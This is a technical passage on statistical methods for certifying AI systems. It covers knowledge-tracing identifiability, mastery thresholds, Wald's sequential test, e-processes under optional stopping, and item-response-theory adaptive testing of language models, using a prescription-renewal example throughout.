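Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that they do not. They gave three sets of parameters that predict the same success rate at every stage of practice:

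| | Starting probability | Learning probability | Guess probability | Slip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Some guessing | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Frequent guessing | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

In all three cases, about 53% of students get the first exercise right. With the first set of parameters, this is because more than half already have the skill, while with the last set, almost none do but students guess well. The choice of parameters affects how much practice students get. Beck and Chang calculated that students need 24 practice opportunities to reach 95% under the first set and 32 under the last.

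Van de Sande explained where the ambiguity comes from. Averaged over many students, the chance of a correct answer after j learning steps is:

success rate = 1 − slip − A × (1 − learning probability)^j, where A = (1 − slip − guess) × (1 − starting probability)

The guess and starting probabilities affect the curve only through A, so any two pairs with the same A give the same curve. A is about 0.42 for all three of Beck and Chang's sets.

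However, the average leaves out information about individual students. If nobody guesses, a student who gets the first exercise right must have the skill and will probably get the second right too. If nearly everyone is guessing, one correct answer is little help in predicting the next. Under the first set of parameters, 51% of students should get both of the first two exercises right, compared with 31% under the last. A researcher can therefore tell the sets apart from each student's sequence of answers, even though the average curves are identical.

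Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, reached the same conclusion from a known result about this class of models. Under mild conditions, only one set of parameters fits the full data. They think researchers had confused this question with semantic model degeneracy, their term for when the best-fitting parameters contradict what the model is supposed to mean, for instance by implying that students who have the skill do worse than those who lack it. They showed that this can happen when students learn differently than the model assumes. More data won't help in that case, because the model is wrong.

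Beck and Chang's own experiment shows that fitted parameters can be implausible. They used data from 360 children who read about 1.95 million words aloud to a computer tutor, and treated each of 3,532 different words as a skill. The fitted model at first implied that children would need 5,306 encounters with the word "Rome" to master it, and 22,313 with "twist". When Beck and Chang gave the fitting program prior beliefs about plausible values, such as a learning probability of around 0.1, the numbers fell to 16 and 15. Yet the two versions predicted which words children would read correctly almost equally well, so a model can match another's predictive accuracy and still be badly wrong about which children have mastered which words.

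Prior beliefs are still a common remedy for problems with identifiability. Pradhan and colleagues still list identifiability among the model's well-known problems, despite the 2017 result, and recommend priors to keep the estimates stable. Their software also produces a range of plausible values for each parameter, while most earlier programs give a single best estimate. This range affects decisions about mastery because a doctor who is unsure of the guess probability needs a longer run of correct answers than one who uses only its average.

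The problem is worse for a single frozen AI system than in any of these studies. Its success rate doesn't jump from an unskilled level to a skilled one, so more answers of the same kind can't show whether a score of 80% comes from skill with occasional slips or from guessing. The tester needs outside evidence about guessing, such as the score of a program that approves everything, or answers from many systems, some of which clearly lack the skill.

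Software built for classrooms may not allow realistic values. The program for fitting the Cognitive Tutors' parameters capped the guess probability at 0.3, and van de Sande describes other researchers who kept both guess and slip below 0.5 because higher values seemed nonsensical. These limits are sensible for students writing code. But if the doctor's guess probability were capped at 0.3, three correct answers would raise the estimate above 0.95, even without learning, and the program that approves everything would very often pass.

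### The same threshold in different models

The 0.95 threshold dates from Corbett and Anderson's tutor, but many newer models of student learning produce a different kind of number. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) tested what happens when designers reuse one model's threshold for another. They applied 12 thresholds between 0.50 and 0.99 to six models, using records from school mathematics in the United States and Taiwan, test preparation in Korea and a university database course in Australia.

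A student-skill sequence is one student's answers on one skill. On the American data, which came from ASSISTments, 88.9% of these sequences reached a mastery threshold of 0.80 under Bayesian knowledge tracing, compared with 11.3% under deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network. The sequences that reached it took an average of 1.4 attempts under Bayesian knowledge tracing and 2.4 under deep knowledge tracing.

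Much of the difference comes from what the two numbers measure. Bayesian knowledge tracing gives the probability that the student has the skill. Deep knowledge tracing gives the probability that the next answer will be correct. The following formula converts the first into the second:

chance that the next answer is correct = p × (1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess

With a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, a student with a 95% chance of mastery has an 86.5% chance of answering the next item correctly. Even a student who certainly has the skill has only a 90% chance, so a threshold of 0.95 on the next answer would keep that student practising forever. When guessing is easy, a system can meet the threshold without having the skill, since a guess probability of 0.8 gives it an 80% chance of getting the next request right, enough for a threshold of 0.80.

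The Australian data may be an example of this reversal. Students answered 72% of questions correctly. At a threshold of 0.80, all four neural models advanced every sequence, while Bayesian knowledge tracing advanced 67% of them. Meng and colleagues attribute the result to the high success rate and the small number of skills (13).

The difference between the two kinds of number doesn't explain the whole gap. Meng and colleagues also smoothed the neural models' output, weighting each new prediction at 30% and the previous smoothed value at 70%, which makes it harder to pass a threshold quickly. But smoothing can't be the main cause either, because a simpler model that also predicts the next answer, but without smoothing, advanced 33% of the ASSISTments sequences, still far below 88.9%.

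Bayesian knowledge tracing also fitted these data poorly. Given one correct and one wrong answer from ASSISTments, it assigned the higher chance of success to the correct one only 57% of the time, compared with 75% for deep knowledge tracing and 50% for random guessing. The 88.9% may therefore include many students whom a better-fitted model would have kept practising. Pradhan and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which adding a forgetting probability to Bayesian knowledge tracing narrowed the gap in accuracy with deep knowledge tracing, but Meng and colleagues tested only the standard version.

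Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed students' success rate after they advanced by at most half a percentage point under Bayesian knowledge tracing. Under deep knowledge tracing on ASSISTments, the rate rose by 13 points, partly because only the strongest students still advanced. In some settings, students with the best earlier records were 3.26 times as likely to advance as those with the weakest.

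Meng and colleagues also looked for the best threshold under 30 different weightings of later success, extra practice and the number of students held back. The average best threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 for the neural models and from 0.50 to 0.89 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. For half of the weightings, the two averages differed by more than 0.10. This is compatible with Pelánek and Řihák's finding that the choice of model matters less than the threshold. Two models can lead to similar decisions if a designer sets the threshold separately for each, but not if the designer copies 0.95 from one to the other.

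## When to stop testing

A tester who has only a mastery threshold knows when to certify a system but not when to give up on it. If the threshold is a streak of correct answers and attempts are unlimited, any system that is sometimes right will eventually pass.

A stopping rule determines, from the answers so far, whether to ask another question. The choice of rule can halve the number of answers a doctor has to check or raise the chance of false certification far above the intended 5%.

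### How long a streak takes

To get five correct answers in a row, a system must first get four in a row and then get the next one right too. If that next answer is wrong, it starts again from nothing. For a system that is right half the time, the average wait is 2 items for one correct answer, 6 for two in a row, 14 for three, 30 for four and 62 for five. For a run of N and a success rate of p, the general formula is:

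average number of items = (p^−N − 1) / (1 − p)

Mane (2023), in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, derives the same average in an equivalent form.

| Success rate | Average wait for 5 in a row | For 10 in a row | For 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62 | 2,046 | about 2.1 million |
| 80% | 10 | 42 | 429 |
| 95% | 6 | 13 | 36 |

Requiring a long streak is an obstacle for the 50% system but not for the 80% one. A doctor who checks ten renewals a day and waits for ten correct in a row would typically certify the 80% system within a week. Waits vary a lot around these averages, and even the 50% system has an 11% chance of getting five correct in a row within its first ten answers.

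The obvious fix is to limit the number of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that attempt dangerous tasks in several steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, finishing the task requires an unbroken streak of successes. The paper shows that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of N successes in a row within B attempts is at most (B − N + 1) × p^N, because a run of N can begin in only B − N + 1 places and has probability p^N of succeeding from each.

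By this bound, a doctor who requires 25 correct answers in a row and gives up after 37 requests has less than a 5% chance of certifying a system that is 80% accurate. But a system that is 95% accurate has only a 44% chance of passing the same test. The streak rule ignores every answer before the latest error, so it needs a very long streak to reject poor systems, and most good systems don't produce one in time.

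### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a better rule for factory inspectors to accept or reject a batch of goods after examining as few items as possible. *Computerized mastery testing system*, a patent by Lewis, Sheehan and colleagues assigned to Educational Testing Service, explains why this can save so much work. A small sample is usually enough to identify a very bad batch, so only middling batches need a long inspection. Likewise, only middling students and AI systems need a long test.

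Wald's method is called the sequential probability ratio test. The doctor would use it as follows:

1. Choose one success rate that is clearly too low and one that is clearly good enough, such as 80% and 95%.
2. Choose the acceptable chance of each kind of error, such as 5% for false certification and 5% for missed competence.
3. Start a score at 1 and multiply it by the likelihood ratio of each answer. A correct answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.
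4. Certify the system if the score reaches an upper limit, reject it if the score falls to a lower limit, and otherwise check another request.

The limits come from the error rates:

upper limit = (1 − chance of missed competence) / chance of false certification = 0.95/0.05 = 19

lower limit = chance of missed competence / (1 − chance of false certification) = 0.05/0.95 = 1/19

Any record that reaches the upper limit is at least 19 times as probable from a 95% system as from an 80% system. An 80% system therefore has at most a 1 in 19 chance of passing, even if every 95% system passes.

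Seventeen correct answers in a row bring the score to 18.6, just short of the limit, and an eighteenth raises it above the limit. An error divides the score by four, which cancels the gain from about eight correct answers.

| Errors so far | Certify at this many correct answers | Reject if the latest error comes after at most this many correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | – |
| 1 | 26 | – |
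| 2 | 34 | – |
| 3 | 42 | 7 |
| 4 | 50 | 15 |

The doctor reaches a decision after an average of about 31 requests if the system is right 95% of the time, and about 23 if it is right 80% of the time. A fixed-length test would need 50 requests, with at most five wrong answers allowed, to keep both error rates below 5%.

The test's stated error rates hold only for the two success rates the doctor chose. A 90% system lies between them, and the test passes it roughly three times in five, usually after more answers than it needs for a system at either chosen rate. If the doctor moves the two rates closer together to be stricter, the number of answers needed rises quickly. Telling a 99% system from a 98% one takes 291 correct answers in a row, about as many as the zero-failure bound requires for a 99% success rate, and each error adds another 68.

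Wald's test also assumes that every item is equally hard for the system. Lewis, Sheehan and colleagues considered this a serious limitation for exams, where questions vary in difficulty. A doctor can reduce the problem by checking requests in random order. If the easy renewals came first, a poor system could pass before the doctor had checked a hard request.

### What the errors cost

Wald's test takes the acceptable error rates as given. Decision theory can derive a threshold from the harm that each error does. Let m be the probability that the system has the skill. If the doctor certifies it, the expected cost is (1 − m) times the cost of false certification. If the doctor doesn't, the expected cost is m times the cost of missed competence. Certifying is the cheaper choice when:

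m > cost of false certification / (cost of false certification + cost of missed competence)

The usual knowledge-tracing threshold of 0.95 implies that false certification is 19 times as bad as missed competence. A doctor who thought false certification was 999 times as bad would need a threshold of 0.999.

This change raises the cost ratio more than fiftyfold, but with the doctor's guess probability of 0.8 and slip probability of 0.1, the run of correct answers needed grows only from 25 to 59, because each correct answer multiplies the odds. A small error in the guess probability matters almost as much. If it is really 0.85, the doctor needs 52 correct answers to reach even the lower threshold. Estimating the guess probability therefore deserves more effort than settling the exact cost ratio.

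The formula puts no penalty on further checking. *Using Bayesian Decision Theory to Design a Computerized Mastery Test* (Lewis and Sheehan, 1990) describes a test that does. The test gives questions in small groups called testlets, and after each testlet the computer passes the candidate, fails the candidate or gives another testlet. One set of penalties in the test's patent is 40 for passing someone who should fail, 20 for failing someone who should pass, and 1 for each extra testlet. According to the patent, choosing these numbers is a policy decision for whoever offers the exam.

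With those costs, the computer should pass a candidate at once if the probability of mastery is at least 0.975. The expected cost of a wrong pass is then at most 0.025 × 40, or 1, which is no more than the cost of another testlet. By the same reasoning, it should fail anyone whose probability is 0.05 or lower. In between, it has to calculate whether another testlet is likely enough to change the decision to be worth giving. If no testlets remain, it passes anyone above 40/60, or about 0.67.

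In a simulation of a professional certification exam, this method halved the average length of the test without making decisions less accurate. Designers also build the testlets to be about equally difficult, which deals with Wald's problem of unequal items.

### The dispute over peeking

Many testers would use an ordinary significance test instead. After some number of requests, the doctor calculates how likely an 80% system would be to make so few errors, and certifies the system if the answer is below 5%. This is sound if the doctor fixes the number of requests beforehand and does the calculation only once. A doctor who repeats it after every request will certify a system with no errors at the 14th request, one with a single error at the 22nd, one with two errors at the 30th and one with three at the 37th. An 80% system has nearly a 10% chance of passing at one of these points, about twice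 what the doctor intended.

Each extra look at the results gives the system another chance to pass by luck. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to get a false positive eventually. Real evaluations end sooner, but their false positive rate can still be high. In *AV-AIVAT* (2026), Li, Chen and Huang simulated a leaderboard whose owner watches an ordinary confidence interval and stops at the first favourable result. When there was no real difference, the owner still announced one 61% of the time.

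Many Bayesians reply that the fault is in the significance test and that peeking is harmless. Two doctors might each see 30 correct answers and one error, though one planned to check exactly 31 requests and the other stopped because the record looked good. If the system is right 80% of the time, a particular sequence of 30 correct answers and one error has probability 0.8^30 × 0.2, whatever the doctor was planning. The likelihood ratio is therefore the same for both doctors, so Bayes' rule moves their odds by the same factor. A significance test treats them differently because it also counts results they might have seen but didn't. Pilditch relies on this argument, which statisticians call the Stopping Rule Principle.

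The argument is correct, but its guarantee holds only on average across systems. If the doctor's starting odds are right, at least 95% of the systems certified at a threshold of 0.95 will have the skill, however the doctor decides when to stop. The guarantee doesn't limit how often a particular poor system passes, and a mistake in the starting odds can have serious consequences.

For example, suppose the doctor starts out 90% confident that the system is right 95% of the time, and otherwise expects it to be right 80% of the time. If the first five answers are correct, the doctor's confidence that the system is the better kind rises above 95%, which is enough to stop testing. An 80% system has a 33% chance of getting its first five answers right, and if it doesn't, the doctor keeps testing and it may pass later. This does little harm if only one system in ten is that poor, as the doctor believes.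 If half of them are, between 25% and 32% of the systems the doctor certifies will be poor.

Clinical trials have the same problem, because researchers examine the results while patients are still joining. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 20 looks at the data. When they stopped each trial as soon as the Bayesian probability that the treatment was better exceeded 0.975, they got false positives in about 13.5% of trials where the treatment made no difference. They had to raise the threshold to about 0.998 to reduce this to 2.5%. Significance tests not corrected for repeated looks did about as badly as the 0.975 rule.

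The two sides agree in some cases. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that Bayesian evidence keeps its error-rate guarantee under optional stopping if the hypothesis under test specifies a single fixed value and the prior does not depend on the sample size. The guarantee can fail when the hypothesis covers many possible values.

When to stop testing an AI system for certification depends largely on who controls the test. A doctor who checks a system for the clinic's own use and has good evidence for the starting odds can reasonably follow the Bayesian argument. But when a state lets companies test their own products, a company gains from stopping at a lucky moment and from assuming optimistic starting odds. The state therefore needs a limit on false certification that holds whatever starting odds the company assumed and whenever it stopped.

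### Evidence as a bet

A statistical tool called an e-process provides such a limit. It is a score that starts at 1 and can never be negative. If the hypothesis being tested is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops. An e-process is easiest to understand as a bet.

The doctor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the system is right no more than 80% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the money by 1.1875, and each error multiplies it by 0.25. If the system is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1, so the doctor breaks even on average. If the system is worse, the doctor loses money on average.

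Nobody can profit on average from a fair game by choosing when to leave. If the doctor had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, leaving at $20 would be profitable on average, so the chance must be at most 1 in 20. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this inequality in 1939. A doctor who certifies the system when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying it, no matter how often the doctor checks the results. Reaching $20 takes 18 correct answers in a row, as in Wald's test.

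The multipliers are also the same as Wald's. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that his test corresponds exactly to the best choice of bet against a known alternative. But Wald's error rates apply when the tester follows a rule fixed in advance. With an e-process, the doctor can stop when the money for checking runs out, resume next month from the same score, and still keep the limit on false certification.

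An e-process lets a tester stop at any time, but this flexibility can make it less likely to detect a real effect. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation with 20 looks at the data, an e-process detected a real treatment effect 72% of the time, compared with 86% for a conventional method designed for a fixed schedule of looks. When the researchers monitored the results continuously, the e-process detected the effect more often than the conventional method. A tester who knows the schedule in advance is probably better off with the conventional method.

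A badly chosen bet can also waste good evidence. The doctor's multipliers suit a system that is right 95% of the time. If the true rate is 88%, errors cost more than correct answers earn, so the money tends to dwindle even though the system is right more than 80% of the time. Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the success rate from the earlier answers and set each new bet accordingly. In their experiments, this method generally detected failures more often than fixed bets did.

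An e-process allows answers to depend on one another, but it requires that the chance of a correct answer never exceed 80%, whatever has happened so far. An average of 80% is not enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the same point about their bound, using a system that either succeeds at every attempt in a campaign or fails at every one. If a prescription system worked perfectly on 80% of days and failed completely on the rest, it would pass a test held on any good day, and the bet would offer no protection, so the doctor should spread the checks over many days.

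### Savings in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have taken up these methods mainly because agents are expensive to test. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that a complex run of a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs in each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Developers may want to repeat such a test whenever they change an agent. In experiments with five models, Wald's test used 78% fewer runs than a test of fixed length. Bhardwaj also recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the runs end before the evidence is strong enough. The doctor needs that verdict too, because a limit on requests can end Wald's test before it reaches either boundary.

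How many evaluations a sequential test saves depends on the comparison. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compared programs that control robots and found that sequential tests needed 25 to 35% fewer evaluations, or about 500 to 700 fewer simulated runs.

Li and colleagues tested poker-playing agents after removing much of the luck of the cards from each result. Without this correction, a typical test needed 74 times as many hands to reach the same precision. That ratio comes from a method whose guarantee holds only approximately until the number of hands is large. With a method designed to be exact at any number of hands, the ratio was only 1.37. It was smaller because the exact method must allow for the largest possible win or loss on a single hand, and this allowance affected the length of the test more than the actual variation did.

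*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to estimate a language model's accuracy on a large benchmark. A smaller model helps predict which answers are wrong, and the evaluator marks mostly the answers where that prediction is least certain. On the 115,700 questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the method reached the required precision after 3,242 marked answers, compared with 8,144 for a standard e-process. On three benchmarks, it needed 54 to 62% fewer marked answers.

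The model still had to answer every question, so most of this saving is in marking. That suits a clinic, where doctors' time costs more than computing. Part of the saving comes from choosing which answers to mark, which doesn't always help. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that picking questions at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

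Some methods stop testing early without a valid guarantee. *CELEUS* tested an earlier method, Cer-Eval, in a simulation designed to expose this weakness. Cer-Eval's intervals should have missed the true value at most 5% of the time, but they missed it 16% of the time because the method used the same answers to divide up the questions and to calculate the interval.

Zhou and colleagues used e-processes to search for types of input on which a system falls below a required success rate. Their automated auditor runs more tests on the types that look weak. They tried it on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model's answers matched human readers' 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but the rate for individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, which a test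 of average accuracy would have missed.

An auditor searching for a failure can stop as soon as they find one. But Zhou and colleagues proved that no test with a valid error rate can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has made the agreed number of attempts, since the next attempt might find a weakness. In their experiments, less capable auditors often passed systems that had a weakness, so a pass shows only that the particular auditor did not find one.

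### Precision and certification

Pilditch, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a tool the institute has released with a different aim. The program, optstop, ends a test when it has measured a success rate precisely enough. After each batch of answers, it calculates a range that should contain the true rate with 97% probability. By default, it stops when that range is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also stop when further answers barely narrow the range, and it can stop repeating a single item while continuing with others.

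Pilditch tested the program optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. The models completed every attempt while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at that point would have skipped between 57 and 97% of the attempts. The score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. More attempts could be skipped with graded scores than with right-or-wrong marks, because each graded answer provides more information. A test with only one or two attempts per item would have fewer to skip.

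In a separate simulation of right-or-wrong items, the ranges contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, when they should have done so 94% of the time. Pilditch points out that the program guarantees a narrow range, but not that the range will contain the true rate as often as stated.

Even a perfectly reliable range may not settle whether to certify a system. If the required success rate is 95% and the range runs from 93% to 97%, optstop ends testing before the doctor can tell whether the system meets the requirement. Wald's test can reach a decision without a precise estimate. It certifies the system after 18 correct answers in a row, although the zero-failure bound shows only that the success rate is probably above 85%. That is enough to choose between 80% and 95%, but it is a poor estimate of how many mistakes the system will make next month. A clinic can use that choice to decide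 whether to stop checking, but it needs a better estimate to plan doctors' workload.

The program's stopping rule is strictest when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It then multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the limit, so the true width must fall below 1 percentage point before testing can stop. This makes sense when testers are looking for a dangerous capability, because one success in 200 attempts may matter a great deal and a short test could easily miss it. None of the nine settings had a success rate below 1%, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

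With prescriptions, the rare events that matter are failures. Pilditch considers rare failures less important when measuring how well a model does something it can clearly do, so the program adds no extra caution near 100%. A range from 95% to nearly 100% could satisfy the program without showing whether a system meets Utah's 99% standard for Legion's second stage. A tester could fix this by recording each disagreement with a physician as a 1 and each agreement as a 0, so that the program treats errors as the rare event.

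## Adaptive tests that choose the next question

Wald's sequential test ignores differences in difficulty between items. A tester who knows how hard each item is can do better by choosing items whose difficulty suits the system. An adaptive test chooses again after every answer, and researchers have used such tests to estimate language models' abilities from a few dozen questions instead of thousands. Most of the items it skips are ones the system would almost certainly get right or wrong. Long runs of correct answers come from the easy items, so an efficient adaptive test produces few of the long runs that reassure a doctor.

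### Item response theory

Item response theory puts test takers and items on one scale. In its two-parameter model, the chance P that a test taker answers an item correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, that chance is 50%. By convention, ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the group whose answers the tester uses to estimate a and b. An ability of 2 is therefore far above that group's average.

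| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer if a = 1 | Chance if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. Two systems with the same number of correct answers on the same items therefore have the same ability, and ranking by ability gives the same order as ranking by score. In the two-parameter model, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so, as Jo and Wilson point out, two systems with equal scores can have different abilities.

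Both models imply that a weak enough test taker always fails an item and a strong enough one always passes it. To allow for guesses and slips, testers add a lower limit c and an upper limit d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The lower limit, c, is the guess probability, and 1 − d is the slip probability, where d is the upper limit. When discrimination is very high, the curve becomes a step. Test takers whose ability is below the item's difficulty succeed with probability c, and those above it succeed with probability d. The all-or-none model of mastery is therefore a special case of this one. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied an extended form of item response theory to 41,871 items from 11 language-model benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in how well the benchmarks measure ability.

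### The adaptive loop

Before an adaptive test can start, someone has to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item from the answers of many earlier test takers. Testers call this calibration. A computer then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the test taker's ability from the answers so far.
2. Choose the unused item that provides the most information about abilities near that estimate.
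3. Mark the answer and update the estimate.
4. Stop if the estimate is precise enough, and otherwise go back to step 2.

Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows down the ability. In the two-parameter model it is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

This is largest when P is 0.5. If the system is almost certain to pass an item, the tester can predict the answer and learns little from seeing it. Information adds up over the items, and the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the ability estimate, is:

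standard error = 1 / √(total information)

Suppose a tester has a large bank of prescription cases, all with a discrimination of 2. A case whose difficulty exactly matches the system's ability then provides 2² × 0.25, or 1 unit of information. The tester starts by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which counts as one more unit. After each answer, the computer finds the system's most probable ability and picks a case with a difficulty close to it.

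| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Correct | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Correct | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Two correct answers move the test to harder cases, and two wrong answers bring it part of the way back. Each answer changes the estimate less as evidence builds up, so early errors have the largest immediate effect. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 11 units of information. The tester has 4.6 units after four items and needs about seven more.

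### Why long runs disappear

If the question bank has suitable questions at every level, a weak system and a strong one will both get about half their questions right, and the difference between them will show in how hard those questions were. Ten correct answers in a row in the middle of an adaptive test are therefore reason to suspect that the bank has run out of hard questions or that the system has seen these ones before.

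When a system can guess correctly, the most informative items are somewhat easier. With a guess probability of 0.25, the system passes the most informative item 68% of the time. That item provides only about 62% as much information as the best item without guessing, so the test has to be about 1.6 times as long.

An item the system passes 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as one it passes half the time, and an item it passes 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth. Skipping such items makes sense for someone who wants to measure the system's ability on a scale, but the doctor cares most about ordinary renewals, which a good system should nearly always get right.

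Suppose ordinary renewals have a difficulty of −2. For the system in the example, with an estimated ability of 0.4, the two-parameter model predicts 99.2% success on them, but it extrapolates from harder items. If the system also slips on 3% of requests, however easy they are, its true success rate on ordinary renewals is 96.2%, with more than four times as many errors as predicted. On items matched to its ability, the same slips lower its chance of success from 50% to 48.5%, and the tester would estimate its ability as only 0.03 lower. A test made up entirely of matched items can't reveal the slips, however long it is, so the doctor has to check ordinary renewals to learn the error rate on them.

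### Testing against a pass mark

Often the tester only needs to know whether a system's ability is above a pass mark. The best questions are then those whose difficulty is near that mark, even if the system's ability is far above it.

Suppose the pass mark is an ability of 1, and the tester wants to tell a system at 1.5 from one at 0.5. Each item has a discrimination of 2 and a guess probability of 0.2. On an item with a difficulty of 1, the stronger system succeeds 78% of the time and the weaker one 42%, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is the stronger one by 1.9. Five correct answers in a row multiply them by 24, which exceeds the limit of 19 in Wald's test. A system whose true ability is 3 would answer almost every such item correctly and would usually finish the test in five items.

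A test designed to estimate that system's ability would soon move to items of difficulty near 3. Systems at 0.5 and 1.5 mostly guess on these and succeed 21% and 24% of the time, so a correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.16. The system would need about 40 of these items, on average, to reach the same limit.

A system well above a pass mark will normally produce a long run of correct answers. If the items are close to the mark in difficulty, the run is good evidence that the system is above the mark, but it shows little about how far above.

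### What the tests save

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built an adaptive test called ATLAS from five public benchmarks. They took models' answers from a public leaderboard, then used 90% of the models to calibrate the questions and the rest to test ATLAS. For HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible ending to a short description, that meant 3,467 models for calibration and 386 for testing.

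The adaptive test ATLAS accounts for correct guesses and picks each item at random from the five most informative. When Li and colleagues set it to stop at a standard error of 0.1, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random items.

That is a clear improvement, but the error is larger than the stopping rule implies. If the standard error were truly 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08. The average error was also about 0.15 on two of the other benchmarks. The test probably stops too soon partly because selecting the most discriminating items tends to favor those whose discrimination was overestimated during calibration.

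ATLAS had less of an advantage when Li and colleagues used it to predict models' ordinary scores on the whole benchmark. On HellaSwag, its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for predictions from 100 random items. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, its predictions from 70 items were off by 3.9 points, compared with 2.6 for 100 random items. A tester who wants a success rate may therefore do just as well with a random sample. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and also concluded that random sampling can compete with more complex methods. They found no amount of shortening that is safe for every benchmark.

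The saving was even larger in medicine. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 38 models 2,815 secret multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exam for medical students, which the exam's designers had calibrated on more than 40,000 students. Each model then took an adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of its ability estimate reached about 0.3. The adaptive test averaged 37 questions and took about eight minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for the full set. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set.

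Most of this saving comes from accepting a less precise estimate. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, random selection needed 89 items to reach about the same precision that adaptive selection reached with 58. Random selection alone would have cut the test by 97%, and adaptive selection removed about a third of the remaining items.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the short test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the whole bank. This is hard to believe, because about half of the neighbouring pairs in the ranking differed by 0.05 or less on the whole bank. With a standard error of 0.3, many of them should have swapped places by chance.

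The study's results show that an adaptive test takes longer when the bank lacks items hard enough for the model. GPT-3.5 needed 23 items and got 57% of them right, about what the theory predicts. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, needed 73 items and got 90% right. Its estimated ability was above 2, but the hardest item had a difficulty of 1.44 and most were close to 0. Today's best models are stronger than o1, so they would need even longer tests on this bank and would produce longer runs of correct answers.

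### The cost of calibration

These savings leave out the work of calibrating the items. Each new item normally needs answers from many test takers, which is expensive when a bank has thousands of items. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict an item's difficulty from its text, using answers from 172 language models on 22 datasets. They call this amortized calibration because the program, once trained, can be reused for all later items. Ability estimates based on its predictions were about as good as those from ordinary calibration.

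They then simulated 200 test takers whose answers followed the Rasch model. To reach a reliability of 95%, adaptive selection needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection, and up to 86% fewer. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because the simulated answers fit the model perfectly. A larger question bank also helped. On a safety benchmark with 5,236 questions, the adaptive test reached the target after 31 questions, but 31 were not enough with a much smaller bank.

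Many tasks, such as summarising a report, have no simple right or wrong answer. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extended adaptive testing to such tasks in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* by allowing scores anywhere between 0 and 1. They kept the usual curve for the expected score and assumed that scores vary most when the expected score is 0.5. Their test compares several models at once and gives more items to those hard to tell apart.

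They calibrated the items on 17 models and ranked four others, then repeated this with different groups of models. With 2% of the items, the adaptive ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the ranking from the full test, compared with 0.62 when the items were chosen at random. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, 0.75 means that about 88% of pairs are in the same order as in the full test's ranking, and 0.62 means about 81%.

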